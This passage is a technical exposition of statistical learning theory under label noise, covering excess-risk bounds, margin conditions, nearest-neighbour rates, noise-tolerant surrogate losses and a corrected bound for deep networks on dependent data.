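Many methods produce a real-valued score and minimise a loss that varies continuously with it, so bounds based on counting labellings do not apply directly. If changing the score by some amount changes the loss by at most L times that amount, the contraction principle bounds the complexity of the losses by L times that of the scores. For the hinge loss of support vector machines, L is 1.

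The proof replaces the losses with scores one example at a time. Fix all the signs except the last, and let A(f) be the sum of the other terms. Averaging over the two values of σₙ gives half the maximum of A(f) + ℓₙ(f) plus half the maximum of A(h) − ℓₙ(h), where f and h range separately over F. Together they equal

½ max over f and h of [A(f) + A(h) + ℓₙ(f) − ℓₙ(h)].

The difference between the two losses is at most L|f(xₙ) − h(xₙ)|. Swapping f and h does not change A(f) + A(h), so we can let f be the function with the higher score at xₙ and drop the absolute value. Splitting the maximum back into two gives the original expression with L f(xₙ) in place of ℓₙ(f). The same step works for the remaining n − 1 examples.

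Many textbooks, like Jiao and colleagues, state the principle for functions that are zero at zero. *RUBRIC* (2026) explains that this restriction is harmless because subtracting a constant from the loss does not change a Rademacher average, since the constant multiplied by random signs averages to zero. A flipped label is also harmless here, because it reverses the direction in which the hinge loss falls but does not change L.

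Contraction is most useful for classes whose size is better measured by the length of the weight vector than by the number of weights. If the scores are linear, with a weight vector of length at most B and feature vectors of length at most r, their Rademacher complexity is at most Br/√n. For random signs σᵢ, the largest signed sum of scores is B times the length of Σσᵢxᵢ. That length is at most r√n on average, regardless of the number of features.

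### The price of symmetric noise

None of these bounds on the noisy risk contains the noise rate. Symmetric noise affects the clean excess risk because we divide the noisy excess risk by 1 − 2ρ to get it. If F contains f*, a bound of √(V/n) therefore needs 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many examples to give the same guarantee as with correct labels, which is about 2.8 times as many at ρ = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ρ = 0.4.

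If each label is flipped with probability ρ, the majority class's lead shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ρ. The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of the lead, so noise multiplies that number by about 1/(1 − 2ρ)². For example, if 55% of the objects at some x belong to class 1, a majority vote among about 270 correct labels collected there has a 95% chance of picking class 1. With 20% of labels flipped, the share of recorded 1s falls to 53%, and the vote needs about 750 labels for the same chance. With 40% flipped, the share falls to 51%, and the vote needs about 6,800.

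Angluin and Laird stated this price as a sample size in 1988. In the version that Diochnos presents, the true labels are deterministic and F is a finite class of M classifiers that contains the true rule. The learner knows an upper bound ρ_b < 1/2 on the noise rate. ERM then returns a classifier with clean risk below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ 2 ln(2M/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2ρ_b)²).

The proof compares the true rule with a bad classifier, one whose clean risk is at least ε. On average, the true rule disagrees with a share ρ of the recorded labels, and a bad classifier disagrees with at least ρ + ε(1 − 2ρ). If every empirical risk in the class is within half of that difference, ε(1 − 2ρ)/2, of its expected value, no bad classifier can have a lower empirical risk than the true rule. Putting this tolerance into Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound gives the sample size. With 1,000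 classifiers and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 23,500 examples if ρ_b = 0.2 and about 212,000 if ρ_b = 0.4. Without noise, the same argument gives about 8,500.

ERM does not use ρ_b. The learner needs it only to decide how much data to collect, and can estimate it from the data. The true rule has the lowest noisy risk, which equals the noise rate ρ, so the lowest empirical risk in a large sample is close to ρ. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries the guesses 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, with a larger fresh sample each time, and stops once the lowest empirical risk is safely below the guess.

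If the true rate is 0.2, the procedure will typically stop at 3/8, after about 1,900 examples in the setting above. With this looser bound, the formula gives a sample size of about 136,000 instead of 23,500. Diochnos proves that, with high probability, 1/2 − ρ_b is at least a quarter of 1/2 − ρ, so the sample size is at most 16 times too large.

### Margin conditions and faster rates

Angluin and Laird's sample size grows like 1/ε², but Diochnos notes that Laird later proved a bound that grows only like 1/ε. The improvement is possible because symmetric noise on deterministic labels keeps the noisy posterior away from 1/2.

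Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each error indicator lies between 0 and 1, while Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance. To compare a classifier f with f̃*, we take the difference between their losses on the same example. This difference is zero wherever they agree, so its variance is at most the probability that they disagree. Suppose the noisy margin |2η̃(x) − 1| is at least h at every x. The noisy excess risk of f is the integral of this margin over the points of disagreement, so if that excess risk is r, the probability of disagreement is at most r/h.

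Bernstein's inequality says, roughly, that chance can hide a difference in risk of about √(variance × V/n). ERM can therefore return a classifier with noisy excess risk r only if r is at most about √((r/h)(V/n)), which means that

r ≲ V/(nh).

The excess risk bounds the variance, and a smaller variance gives a tighter bound on the excess risk. A rigorous proof has to apply this reasoning to many classifiers at once. One way to do this, which Jiao and colleagues describe as peeling, is to sort the classifiers into shells by excess risk, prove a bound for each shell and add up the failure probabilities.

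The requirement |2η(x) − 1| ≥ h is Massart's margin condition, here applied to the noisy posterior. If F contains the Bayes classifier and h > √(V/n), Massart and Nédélec prove that the expected excess risk of ERM is at most a constant times

(V/(nh)) (1 + log(nh²/V)).

For smaller h, the bound is of order √(V/n), the same as with no margin. In the worst case, no method can beat the smaller of √(V/n) and V/(nh) by more than a constant factor. The logarithm in the upper bound is unnecessary for some classes, but it is necessary for half-spaces in two or more dimensions unless h is close to 1.

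If the true labels are deterministic, η(x) is 0 or 1, and symmetric noise moves it to ρ or 1 − ρ. The noisy margin is then 1 − 2ρ everywhere. Substituting h = 1 − 2ρ bounds the noisy excess risk by a multiple of V/(n(1 − 2ρ)), up to the logarithm, and dividing by 1 − 2ρ gives a clean excess risk of order

V / (n(1 − 2ρ)²).

The bound again depends on the noise rate only through n(1 − 2ρ)², even inside the logarithm. It applies once n(1 − 2ρ)² exceeds V. Below that point, the slow bound on the clean risk is at least of order 1, so it gives no useful guarantee. With V = 10, n must exceed 250 at 40% noise and 25,000 at 49%.

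Massart noise with flip rates of at most ρ_max < 1/2 also leaves a margin of at least 1 − 2ρ_max, so the same upper bound holds with ρ_max in place of ρ. Conversely, deterministic labels with Massart noise can produce any noisy posterior with that margin, so the lower bound of Massart and Nédélec applies directly to Massart noise.

Earlier bounds used the Bayes risk instead of the margin. Massart and Nédélec cite one by Devroye and Lugosi that, for noisy labels, is of order √(ρV/n) up to a logarithm. With a quarter of the labels wrong (ρ = 0.25), V = 10 and n = 10,000, this bound is about 0.016, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the margin-based bound V/(n(1 − 2ρ)) is 0.002.

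Few real posteriors keep a fixed distance from 1/2. Tsybakov's margin condition is weaker, and requires only that for some α ≥ 0 and some constant C,

P(0 < |η(X) − 1/2| < ξ) ≤ Cξ^α for every ξ > 0.

A large α means that few objects have a label probability close to 1/2, and α = 0 imposes no restriction. Repeating the calculation above with this condition gives an excess risk of order (V/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)). The exponent is 1/2 for α = 0 and 2/3 for α = 1, and it approaches 1 as α grows. Symmetric noise multiplies each probability's distance from 1/2 by 1 − 2ρ, so it increases C but does not change α.

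In the running example, the noisy posterior crosses 1/2 at a constant slope, so α = 1. By a large-sample approximation, the average noisy excess risk of ERM over the cutoff rules is 0.33 n^(−2/3). For 1,000 records this is 0.003, compared with the bound of 0.05 from Rademacher complexity. The learned cutoff is typically about 0.08 away from 0.8, which adds about 0.007 on average to the excess risk measured on correct labels, compared with a noise bias of 0.09.

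If the noise in the running example were symmetric, there would be no noise bias, and the clean excess risk would be about 0.26 (n(1 − 2ρ)²)^(−2/3). This gives the following figures for 1,000 records. The last is the roughest, because 1,000 records at 40% noise are equivalent to only 40 correctly labeled ones.

| Wrong labels | Records needed, relative to correct labels | Bound on clean excess risk from Rademacher complexity | Approximate clean excess risk |
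|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 0.12 | 0.009 |
| 40% | 25 | 0.25 | 0.023 |

Estimation error can also depend on where the posterior is near 1/2. Blaschzyk and Steinwart (2016), in *Improved Classification Rates under Refined Margin Conditions*, assume that this happens only close to the decision boundary. They study the histogram rule, which divides the feature space into cubes and takes a majority vote in each. They bound its excess risk separately near the boundary and far from it. Far from the boundary, the excess risk falls like 1/n, and balancing the two parts gives faster rates than Tsybakov's condition alone. Label noise can break their assumption without adding any noise bias. If almost half of the labels flip in a region far from the boundary, the best prediction there stays the same, but the noisy posterior is close to 1/2,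 and the region becomes as hard to learn as the boundary.

### Nearest-neighbour rates

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier does not search a fixed class, so its error analysis looks different. Under symmetric noise, and under smoothness conditions with d ≥ 5 features, Cannings and colleagues prove that its excess risk is approximately

A/(k(1 − 2ρ)²) + B(k/n)^(4/d),

where A and B depend on the population but not on the noise. The first term comes from chance in the vote of k neighbours. The second arises because the neighbours lie some distance from x, where the posterior may differ.

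Label noise increases only the estimation error. Near the boundary, it flattens the posterior and reduces the distortion from averaging over distant neighbours by the same factor, so the boundary shifts by the same amount as with correct labels. The vote is as random as before, but the correct class has a smaller expected lead, so the vote picks the wrong class more often.

The first term disappears only if k grows with n. Cannings and colleagues point out that an earlier study by Okamoto and Nobuhiro got poor results under noise because it used small samples and small k. With k = 1, the classifier copies the label of the closest example, whether or not that label was flipped.

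Noise increases the best k by the factor (1 − 2ρ)^(−2d/(d+4)), which is 2.8 for d = 5 and ρ = 0.3. In that case, keeping the k that is best for correct labels would make the excess risk about 3.3 times as large as without noise, instead of 2.3 times with the best k. With the best k, the excess risk is proportional to (n(1 − 2ρ)²)^(−4/(d+4)). The exponent is the same as for correct labels, so the noise again changes only the effective sample size. The support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel behaves similarly. Cannings and colleagues show that, if the noise becomes symmetric near the boundary, the known bound on its rate of convergence has the same exponent as without noise.

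Class-conditional noise biases the ordinary nearest-neighbour vote, even in large samples. In an example from Reeve and Kabán's *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise*, 30% of true 1s and 10% of true 0s flip, and the clean posterior is 0.58 for a third of the population. The noisy posterior there is 0.45, so the vote favours the wrong class, and the excess risk levels off at about 0.07 as the sample grows.

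They analyse a robust version of the k-nearest-neighbour classifier that first estimates the flip rates. It computes the share of recorded 1s among the k nearest neighbours of each training point. The smallest share estimates ρ₀ and the largest estimates 1 − ρ₁, provided that the clean posterior gets arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 somewhere in the population. To classify x, it compares the share of recorded 1s among the neighbours of x with ½(1 + ρ₀ − ρ₁), computed from these estimates, instead of with 1/2. In the running example this threshold is 0.35, which restores the correct cutoff.

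Let λ measure the smoothness of the clean posterior relative to the spread of the data (λ = β/d for a posterior of smoothness β on d well-spread features), and let α be Tsybakov's exponent. Reeve and Kabán bound the excess risk of the robust classifier by a constant times

(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)^(−(α+1)) (log n / n)^(λ(α+1)/(2λ+1)).

The exponent of n is the best possible for correct labels, so the noise adds a constant factor and a logarithmic factor. In the running example, λ = α = 1, so the excess risk falls roughly like n^(−2/3) instead of levelling off at 0.09, and the constant factor from the noise is 1/0.5² = 4.

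Their factor is larger than necessary. The noisy posterior varies only 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ times as much as the clean one, but the proof doesn't use this, which keeps the formulas simple. Using the smaller variation and choosing k accordingly gives a bound that depends on the noise only through n(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)², apart from the logarithm. This is the effective sample size from the symmetric case, where ρ₀ + ρ₁ = 2ρ. The factor in the running example then falls from 4 to about 2.5.

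Noise can also change the exponent. This happens when Cai and Wei's relative signal exponent exceeds 1, as described earlier. It can also happen when the flip rates ρ₀ and ρ₁ are hard to estimate. If the features are unbounded, the posterior may approach 0 and 1 only in the tails of the distribution, where there are few examples from which to estimate these rates. Reeve and Kabán study this case in *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019). The best achievable rate then depends on how quickly the posterior approaches its extremes in the tails, and it can be strictly slower than the rate for correct labels.

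## Restricted function classes and surrogate losses

The upper bound of Zhu and colleagues assumes that the class F contains the noisy Bayes classifier f̃*. In practice F may not contain it, and most methods minimise a smoother surrogate loss that is easier to optimise than the 0-1 loss. Either of these can add excess risk, even when data are unlimited and the noise leaves the Bayes classifier unchanged.

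### Noise bias within a class

As shown earlier, symmetric noise does not change which classifier in a class is best. Noise that varies with x can change which classifier in a restricted class is best, even if f̃* and f* agree everywhere. Suppose the features take only two values, a and b. At a, which has 60% of the objects, the true label is always 1, but 45% of the labels flip. At b, which has the other 40%, the true label is always 0 and no labels flip. Most recorded labels at a are still 1, so f̃* equals f* and the noise bias is zero. If F contains only the two constant classifiers, the best one under the true labels always predicts 1 and has a risk of 40%. But only 33% of the recorded labels are 1, so the best one under the recorded labels always predicts 0, which has a true risk of 60%.

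| Classifier | Clean risk | Noisy risk |
|---|---|---|
| f* and f̃* (1 at a, 0 at b) | 0 | 0.27 |
| Always 1 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Always 0 | 0.6 | 0.33 |

The best classifier in the class is "always 1" under clean labels and "always 0" under noisy labels, so the noise bias within the class, R(g) − R(f_F), is 0.2. The split through f_F consists of this bias and a textbook class error of 0.4. The split through f̃* has no noise bias and a class error of 0.6.

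The ranking changes because a mistake at x raises the noisy risk by only 1 − 2ρ(x) times the amount it raises the clean risk. Mistakes at a therefore add 0.06 to the noisy risk instead of 0.6, while mistakes at b count in full. The ranking would reverse once the flip rate at a passed 1/6, when only 10% of all labels are wrong. As in the running example, the problem cannot be detected from the noisy sample alone, because a correctly labelled population with 55% of the objects at a in class 1 would produce the same data.

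The 0-1 loss tolerates flip rates that vary with x if they stay below 1/2 and some classifier in F has zero clean risk, because the noise only reduces the weight of each mistake and that classifier makes none. Manwani and Sastry show that tolerance can fail when no classifier in F has zero clean risk. In their counterexample, a curved boundary separates 16 equally likely points, and F contains only linear classifiers, the best of which gets two points wrong. They flip 12.5% of the labels at one of those two points and 40% at three other points. A line that gets four points wrong then has a noisy risk about 0.009 lower than the line that gets two wrong.

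Manwani and Sastry argue that the condition is mild, because one can define the ideal labels as those that f* assigns and count all other variation as noise, so that f* makes no errors by definition. This does not help a learner whose class excludes f*, as in the two-point example, where f* already makes no errors.

### The class error in the oracle inequality

The oracle inequality holds for any classifier, so it also covers restricted classes. It only needs the noisy excess risk written as two terms:

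R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ P(M(X) ≤ κ) + (1/κ)([R̃(f̂) − R̃(g)] + [R̃(g) − R̃(f̃*)]).

The second bracket is the class error measured in noisy risk. More data does not reduce it, and the factor 1/κ magnifies both it and the sampling error.

In the two-point example, the relative signal strength M is 0.1 at a and 1 at b. If κ is just below 0.1, neither point has a weak signal, so the first term is zero. With unlimited data, f̂ is g, which always predicts 0, and the class error in noisy risk is 0.33 − 0.27 = 0.06. The bound therefore approaches 0.06/0.1 = 0.6 as κ approaches 0.1, which equals the clean excess risk of g. The bound is tight because all of g's mistakes are at a, where the signal is weakest. For the classifier that always predicts 1, whose mistakes are all at b, the best bound is 1.0, while the true excess risk is 0.4.

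A class can thus look almost adequate on noisy labels but be very poor on clean ones. Comparing "always 0" with f̃* on held-out noisy data would show a difference of only six percentage points.

### Optimisation error

Even with a suitable class, finding the member that disagrees with the fewest labels can be hard. According to *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, minimising the 0-1 loss is NP-complete for many common classes.

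Angluin and Laird's proof for monotone conjunctions, which Diochnos presents, shows how noise makes it hard to find the conjunction with the fewest disagreements. The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every link in a network with n nodes. It gives each node a feature and an example with label 1 in which only that feature is 0. For each link, it adds n + 1 copies of an example with label 0 in which only the features of the link's two end nodes are 0. A conjunction over a set C of features gets one example wrong for each node in C and n + 1 wrong for each link that C does not touch, so the conjunction with the fewest disagreements gives the smallest set that touches every link. If the labels were correct, the search would be easy, because the conjunction of all features that equal 1 in every positive example would fit the sample perfectly.

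Some function classes remain easy to learn under label noise. For example, if the true rule depends only on how many features equal 1, predicting the majority label for each count minimises disagreements with the noisy labels among rules of this kind.

If an algorithm stops short of the minimum, the oracle inequality also divides its optimisation error by κ, so in the two-point example an extra 0.01 of noisy risk can mean an extra 0.1 of clean risk.

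### Surrogate losses and calibration

Most methods avoid this search by minimising a surrogate loss. The classifier computes a score s(x) and predicts 1 if the score is positive. With the labels coded as y = +1 and y = −1, let z = y·s(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − z), the exponential loss is e^(−z) and the squared loss is (1 − z)². All four are convex, so if the score is linear in the weights, a descent algorithm will not get stuck in a poor local minimum.

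A surrogate is calibrated if, at each x, the score that minimises the average loss has the same sign as η(x) − 1/2. For the logistic loss this score is log(η(x)/(1 − η(x))), which is positive exactly when η(x) > 1/2. With noisy labels the same argument applies to η̃, so minimising a calibrated surrogate over all functions yields f̃* rather than f*. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) notes that strictly proper losses, which reward correct probabilities, recover the noisy posterior in the limit. In the running example, the logistic score crosses zero at x = 0.8, and the noise bias is still 0.09.

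Calibration also lets us convert one excess risk into another. For the hinge loss, the 0-1 excess risk is at most the hinge excess risk, a result that *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) calls the comparison theorem. For the logistic loss, let E be the noisy logistic excess risk of f. Wherever f has the wrong sign, its expected loss is at least that of a score of zero, which exceeds the minimum by at least (2η̃(x) − 1)²/2. Averaging over x gives

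R̃(f) − R̃(f̃*) ≤ √(2E).

If the surrogate excess risk is 0.001, the 0-1 excess risk is at most 0.001 for the hinge loss and at most 0.045 for the logistic loss. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) cites two theorems by Frongillo and Waggoner that explain the difference. Consistent piecewise linear surrogates always have a linear bound, while convex Lipschitz losses that are locally strictly convex have a square-root bound at best. Some smooth losses also have linear bounds, including those in *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026).

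A margin condition also restores a linear bound. If the true labels are deterministic and the noise is symmetric with rate ρ, the noisy margin is 1 − 2ρ everywhere. The noisy 0-1 excess risk is then at most 2E/(1 − 2ρ), and the clean excess risk is at most 2E/(1 − 2ρ)². With 30% noise, the bound on the clean excess risk is 12.5E.

These conversions compare f with the best of all functions. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) notes that the classical theory assumes a class containing every measurable function, and that extending it to restricted classes is a long-standing challenge. *Beyond Tsybakov* (2025) describes H-consistency bounds, which address this by relating the surrogate and 0-1 estimation errors within the same class. In general, these bounds include extra terms called minimisability gaps. A minimisability gap is the lowest risk in F minus the risk from choosing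 the best member of F separately at each x, and it does not shrink with more data.

For the constant classifiers in the two-point example, the gap on noisy labels is 0.06 for the 0-1 loss and 0.22 for the logistic loss. Minimising the logistic loss finds the best constant exactly, but the bound guarantees only that it comes within about 0.6 of the best constant's noisy risk.

### The Long and Servedio counterexample

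In other restricted classes, a calibrated surrogate can fail badly. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, restate a theorem they published in 2010 about convex losses that decrease smoothly to zero, such as the logistic and exponential losses. For each such loss and each symmetric noise rate between 0 and 1/2, they construct a population on three points in the plane. A linear classifier can separate the two classes with a margin, but the one that minimises the loss on noisy labels gets half of the clean labels wrong.

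*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) describes a data set in which every true label is 1. A quarter of the objects are at (1, 0), half at (γ, −γ) and a quarter at (γ, 5γ), where γ is small. The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with no constant term, and the weights (1, 0) classify every object correctly. For γ = 0.05 and 20% label noise, however, the logistic loss is lowest at weights of about (1.64, 2.60), which misclassify the objects at (γ, −γ) by giving them a score of about −0.05.

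The flipped labels at (1, 0) cause this. A large w₁ would make the classifier confidently wrong on them and add a large loss, so w₁ stays small. The scores of the other objects are then close to zero, and raising w₂ lowers the loss, because it raises the score at (γ, 5γ) five times as much as it lowers the score at (γ, −γ). *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) reports a similar pattern for LogitBoost on a 21-feature version of the problem, where mislabelled examples with large margins had much more weight than the individual examples that the classifier got wrong.

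None of the earlier terms accounts for this loss of accuracy. Symmetric noise adds no bias, F contains f*, and the calculation assumes unlimited data. The split needs one more classifier, g_φ, which has the lowest noisy surrogate risk in F:

R(f̂) − R(g) = [R(f̂) − R(g_φ)] + [R(g_φ) − R(g)].

The first bracket is now the sampling error, and the second is a surrogate error, which is 0.5 here.

This is consistent with calibration, because no linear function without a constant term attains the best score for the logistic loss, log 4, at all three points. Mansour and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to the linear class. They show that boosting the same losses with richer models, such as decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers, recovers the Bayes classifier on these data at any noise level. They also extend the counterexample to proper losses that treat the two classes differently,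 for which the error can exceed 1/2. Their analysis assumes training on the whole population, so it does not cover sampling error.

### Losses that tolerate noise

Manwani and Sastry find that the squared loss tolerates symmetric noise for linear classifiers. The best weights are the average of y·x multiplied by a matrix that does not depend on the labels. Noise with flip rate ρ < 1/2 multiplies this average by 1 − 2ρ, which shrinks the scores but leaves their signs unchanged. If the flip rate varies with x, noise no longer scales the average by a single constant, and tolerance can fail. They conclude that other losses they study, including the hinge and exponential losses, do not tolerate noise.

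A method that tolerates label noise can still be less accurate than one that does not. In the simulation by Cannings and colleagues described earlier, the squared loss gives an error of about 9% at every symmetric noise rate below 1/2. Linear discriminant analysis does not tolerate noise, but its error is slightly lower even with 30% of the labels flipped.

Ghosh and colleagues gave a general condition for two classes, and Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to K classes. A loss L is symmetric if its sum over all K possible labels is a constant C, whatever the prediction. Under symmetric noise, the noisy surrogate risk is then

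ρC/(K − 1) + (1 − Kρ/(K − 1)) R_L(f),

where R_L is the clean surrogate risk. For ρ < (K − 1)/K this increases with R_L, so noise does not change the minimiser in any class. The 0-1 loss satisfies the condition, as does the mean absolute error, which is one minus the predicted probability of the recorded label. The cross-entropy loss, the multi-class version of the logistic loss, does not.

With two classes, the only convex symmetric loss is the unhinged loss, 1 − z, up to constants. To keep the scores finite, the learner must limit the length of the weight vector. The best weights then point in the direction of the average of y·x. On the three-point data above, these weights classify every object correctly at any noise rate below 1/2. Long and Servedio construct a second population in which the unhinged loss fails even without noise. A quarter of the objects are at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ,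 √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ), all again with label 1. The average points too far upwards, so the objects at (γ, −2γ) get a negative score.

The table shows the clean error for each loss on both populations, with γ = 0.05.

| Loss | First population, correct labels | First, 20% flipped | Second population, correct labels | Second, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
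| Squared | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unhinged | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On correct labels, the logistic loss has no minimiser here because larger weights always reduce it, but training still leads to a perfect separator. For the squared and unhinged losses, noise does not change the error on either population, because it shrinks the average of y·x without changing its direction. But even without noise, the squared loss fails on both populations and the unhinged loss fails on the second. Long and Servedio add that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

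If the flip rate varies with x, the known guarantee for symmetric losses also requires the lowest clean surrogate risk to be zero, according to *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*. The two-point example violates this condition, and minimizing the mean absolute error there gives "always 0", as minimizing the 0-1 loss does.

Symmetric losses can also make models hard to train. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, attribute underfitting with the mean absolute error to gradients that vanish during training. They make any loss symmetric by subtracting its average over the classes. For cross-entropy, this gives a multi-class version of the unhinged loss. They prove that this is essentially the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike and does not penalise a higher score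 for the labelled class.

### What recent bounds cover

Several recent papers bound the effect of noise on a surrogate loss, but they bound different terms. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* relaxes the symmetry condition. It defines the variation ratio v as the steepest slope of the loss, as a function of the predicted probability, divided by its shallowest slope. The ratio is 1 for the mean absolute error, about 2.7 for the loss e^(−p) and infinite for cross-entropy. Under symmetric noise, the clean surrogate risk of the best noisy fit exceeds that of the best clean fit by at most

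(v − 1) ρ/((1 − ρ)K − 1),

if we scale the loss so that its shallowest slope is 1. The proof is the calculation for symmetric losses, except that the sum over labels can now vary by up to v − 1. With ten classes and the loss e^(−p), the bound is 0.14 at 40% noise. At 80% noise it is 1.37, close to the largest possible difference of 1.72. This is a bound on the noise bias within the class, measured in surrogate risk. It contains neither sampling error nor class error.

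A second theorem covers noise that depends on the true label or on x, if the true label remains the most common one at every x and the best function in the function class reaches the lowest possible clean loss. The theorem's bound can fail without the last condition. For the mean absolute error the bound is zero, but the gap is 0.2 in the two-point example, where no constant reaches the lowest possible loss.

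The same paper shows that a loss can be fully tolerant of label noise without being symmetric, provided that v is at most the probability of the true label divided by that of the most common wrong label. With ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, this ratio is 2.25. At that noise level on CIFAR-10, a variation-bounded form of cross-entropy reached 64% accuracy, compared with 19% for ordinary cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, a normalised cross-entropy that satisfies the symmetry condition exactly reached 25%, compared with 56% for ordinary cross-entropy.

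Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, derive conditions for both kinds of tolerance in losses built from functions of one variable, assuming that x determines the true label. Their results concern population minimisers, so they rule out bias from label noise under the paper's assumptions but do not bound the sampling error. Hu and Ma also observe that networks trained with earlier robust losses can lose accuracy late in training.

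*rSDNet* (Jana and Ghosh, 2026) also bounds the noise bias within a class of networks, for a family of losses based on statistical divergences. The bound has the same noise factor, ρ/((1 − ρ)K − 1). For the loss in this family that measures squared distance between probabilities, the bound is 0.72 with ten classes and 40% symmetric noise. If the true labels are almost certain and the network is flexible enough, the actual gap is about 0.18, because the network learns to give the true class a probability of 0.6. It still predicts the true class every time, so the noise bias in 0-1 risk is zero despite the gap in surrogate risk.

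Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound the increase in risk from replacing one surrogate loss with another. They consider a smooth loss, such as cross-entropy, whose linear approximation at zero is the multi-class unhinged loss. The minimiser of this smooth loss has an unhinged risk within R²βc^(2(l−1))r² of the lowest in the class. Here R limits the length of the feature vectors, β measures the curvature of the loss, l is the number of layers, c limits the slope of the activation function and r limits the product of the weight norms. When the weights are small enough, cross-entropy therefore has nearly the same noise tolerance and weaknesses as the unhinged loss.

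Two other papers include the sample size. *NCSAM Noise-Compensated Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Noisy Label Learning* (2026) bounds the clean risk rather than the excess risk. It uses a PAC-Bayes argument, so the bound applies to the average risk of randomly perturbed networks. If a share α of the labels is wrong, the bound multiplies the training risk on the full sample by 1/(1 − α) and computes the sampling term from only the (1 − α)n correctly labeled examples. At α = 0.4 the multiplier is 1.67, and a perfect classifier disagrees with 40% of the recorded labels, so for the 0-1 loss its bound would be at least 0.67 even with unlimited data.

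*Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (2026) studies training on altered copies of the examples. Its bounds combine a sampling term of order 1/√n with noise terms that are proportional to the noise rate and do not vanish as n grows. As with the bound of Im and Grigas, every wrong label increases these bounds, even where the noise leaves the best classifier unchanged. According to the paper, the noise terms can make the bounds loose or vacuous.

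## A bound for deep networks and dependent data

The bounds on estimation error described so far assume independent examples, and most leave the class error unspecified. For deep networks trained on noisy labels, Liu and colleagues let successive examples depend on each other and bound the class error in terms of the size of the network's weights. Some steps of their proof fail, so we rederive and correct the bound.

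### The set-up

The features lie in the cube [0,1]^d. A ReLU network of depth D passes them through D hidden layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and replaces negative entries with zero. A final linear layer produces K scores, one per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

The norm of a layer is the largest sum, over its units, of the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights and bias. The class F contains all networks of a given width and depth for which the norm of the last layer, times the product of max{norm, 1} over the hidden layers, is at most B. Every score of such a network is at most B in absolute value.

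The comparator f₀ is the function with the lowest expected loss on correct labels. Liu and colleagues assume that f₀ is the softmax of a score function κ₀ with smoothness τ. For τ = 2, the first derivatives of κ₀ change at most in proportion to distance. Because κ₀ is also bounded, f₀ never assigns a class a probability of exactly 0 or 1. They also assume that the training loss changes by at most λ times the change in the scores, which holds for cross-entropy and mean absolute error.

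The examples form a stationary sequence, so a stretch of given length has the same distribution wherever it starts. The β-mixing coefficient β_a measures how strongly events at least a steps later depend on the history of the sequence. For a stationary Markov process, *Contrastive learning of strong-mixing continuous-time stochastic processes* (2021) defines it as the average total variation distance between the distribution a steps after a known start and the long-run distribution. A sequence is β-mixing if β_a goes to zero as a grows. For independent examples, β_a is zero for every a ≥ 1.

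For example, suppose each record copies the previous one with probability 0.9 and is otherwise a fresh draw, much as neighbouring video frames tend to show the same object. The next a records are all copies of the current one with probability 0.9^a, and β_a = 0.9^a if the features are continuous.

Write L̃(f) for the expected loss of f on recorded labels, using the loss that the network was trained with. With n = aμ, where a is the length of a block of examples and μ a number of blocks, the theorem of Liu and colleagues bounds the average of |L̃(f̂) − L̃(f₀)| by a constant times

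λ√K [ B√(D + 2 + log d)/√(na) + nβ_a/a + B^(−τ/(d+1)) ].

The first two terms are the statistical error and the third is the class error.

### Splitting the error

Let f̄ be the network in F whose scores are closest to κ₀, and let L̂ be the average loss on the noisy sample. Then

L̃(f̂) − L̃(f₀) = [L̃(f̂) − L̂(f̂)] + [L̂(f̂) − L̂(f̄)] + [L̂(f̄) − L̃(f̄)] + [L̃(f̄) − L̃(f₀)].

As in the earlier argument for ERM, the first three brackets add up to at most 2Δ, where Δ is now the largest gap between L̂ and L̃ over F. The fourth is at most λ times the average distance between the scores of f̄ and κ₀. So

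L̃(f̂) − L̃(f₀) ≤ 2Δ + λ · (distance from κ₀ to F).

Liu and colleagues state this inequality for the absolute value of the left side, which makes it false. The second bracket can be far below zero, so the proof can drop it when bounding the difference from above, but not when bounding its absolute value. Suppose that class 1 has probability 0.9 for every object and that 30% of the labels flip at random. Class 1 then makes up 66% of the recorded labels. With enough data, a network trained with cross-entropy outputs 0.66 and has an expected noisy loss of 0.64, while f₀ outputs 0.9 and has an expected noisy loss of 0.85. The absolute difference approaches 0.21, whereas the right side of the theorem goes to zero if B grows slowly with n. The inequality holds without the absolute value. With correct labels, the absolute value makes no difference, because f₀ then has the lowest possible loss.

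### Independent blocks

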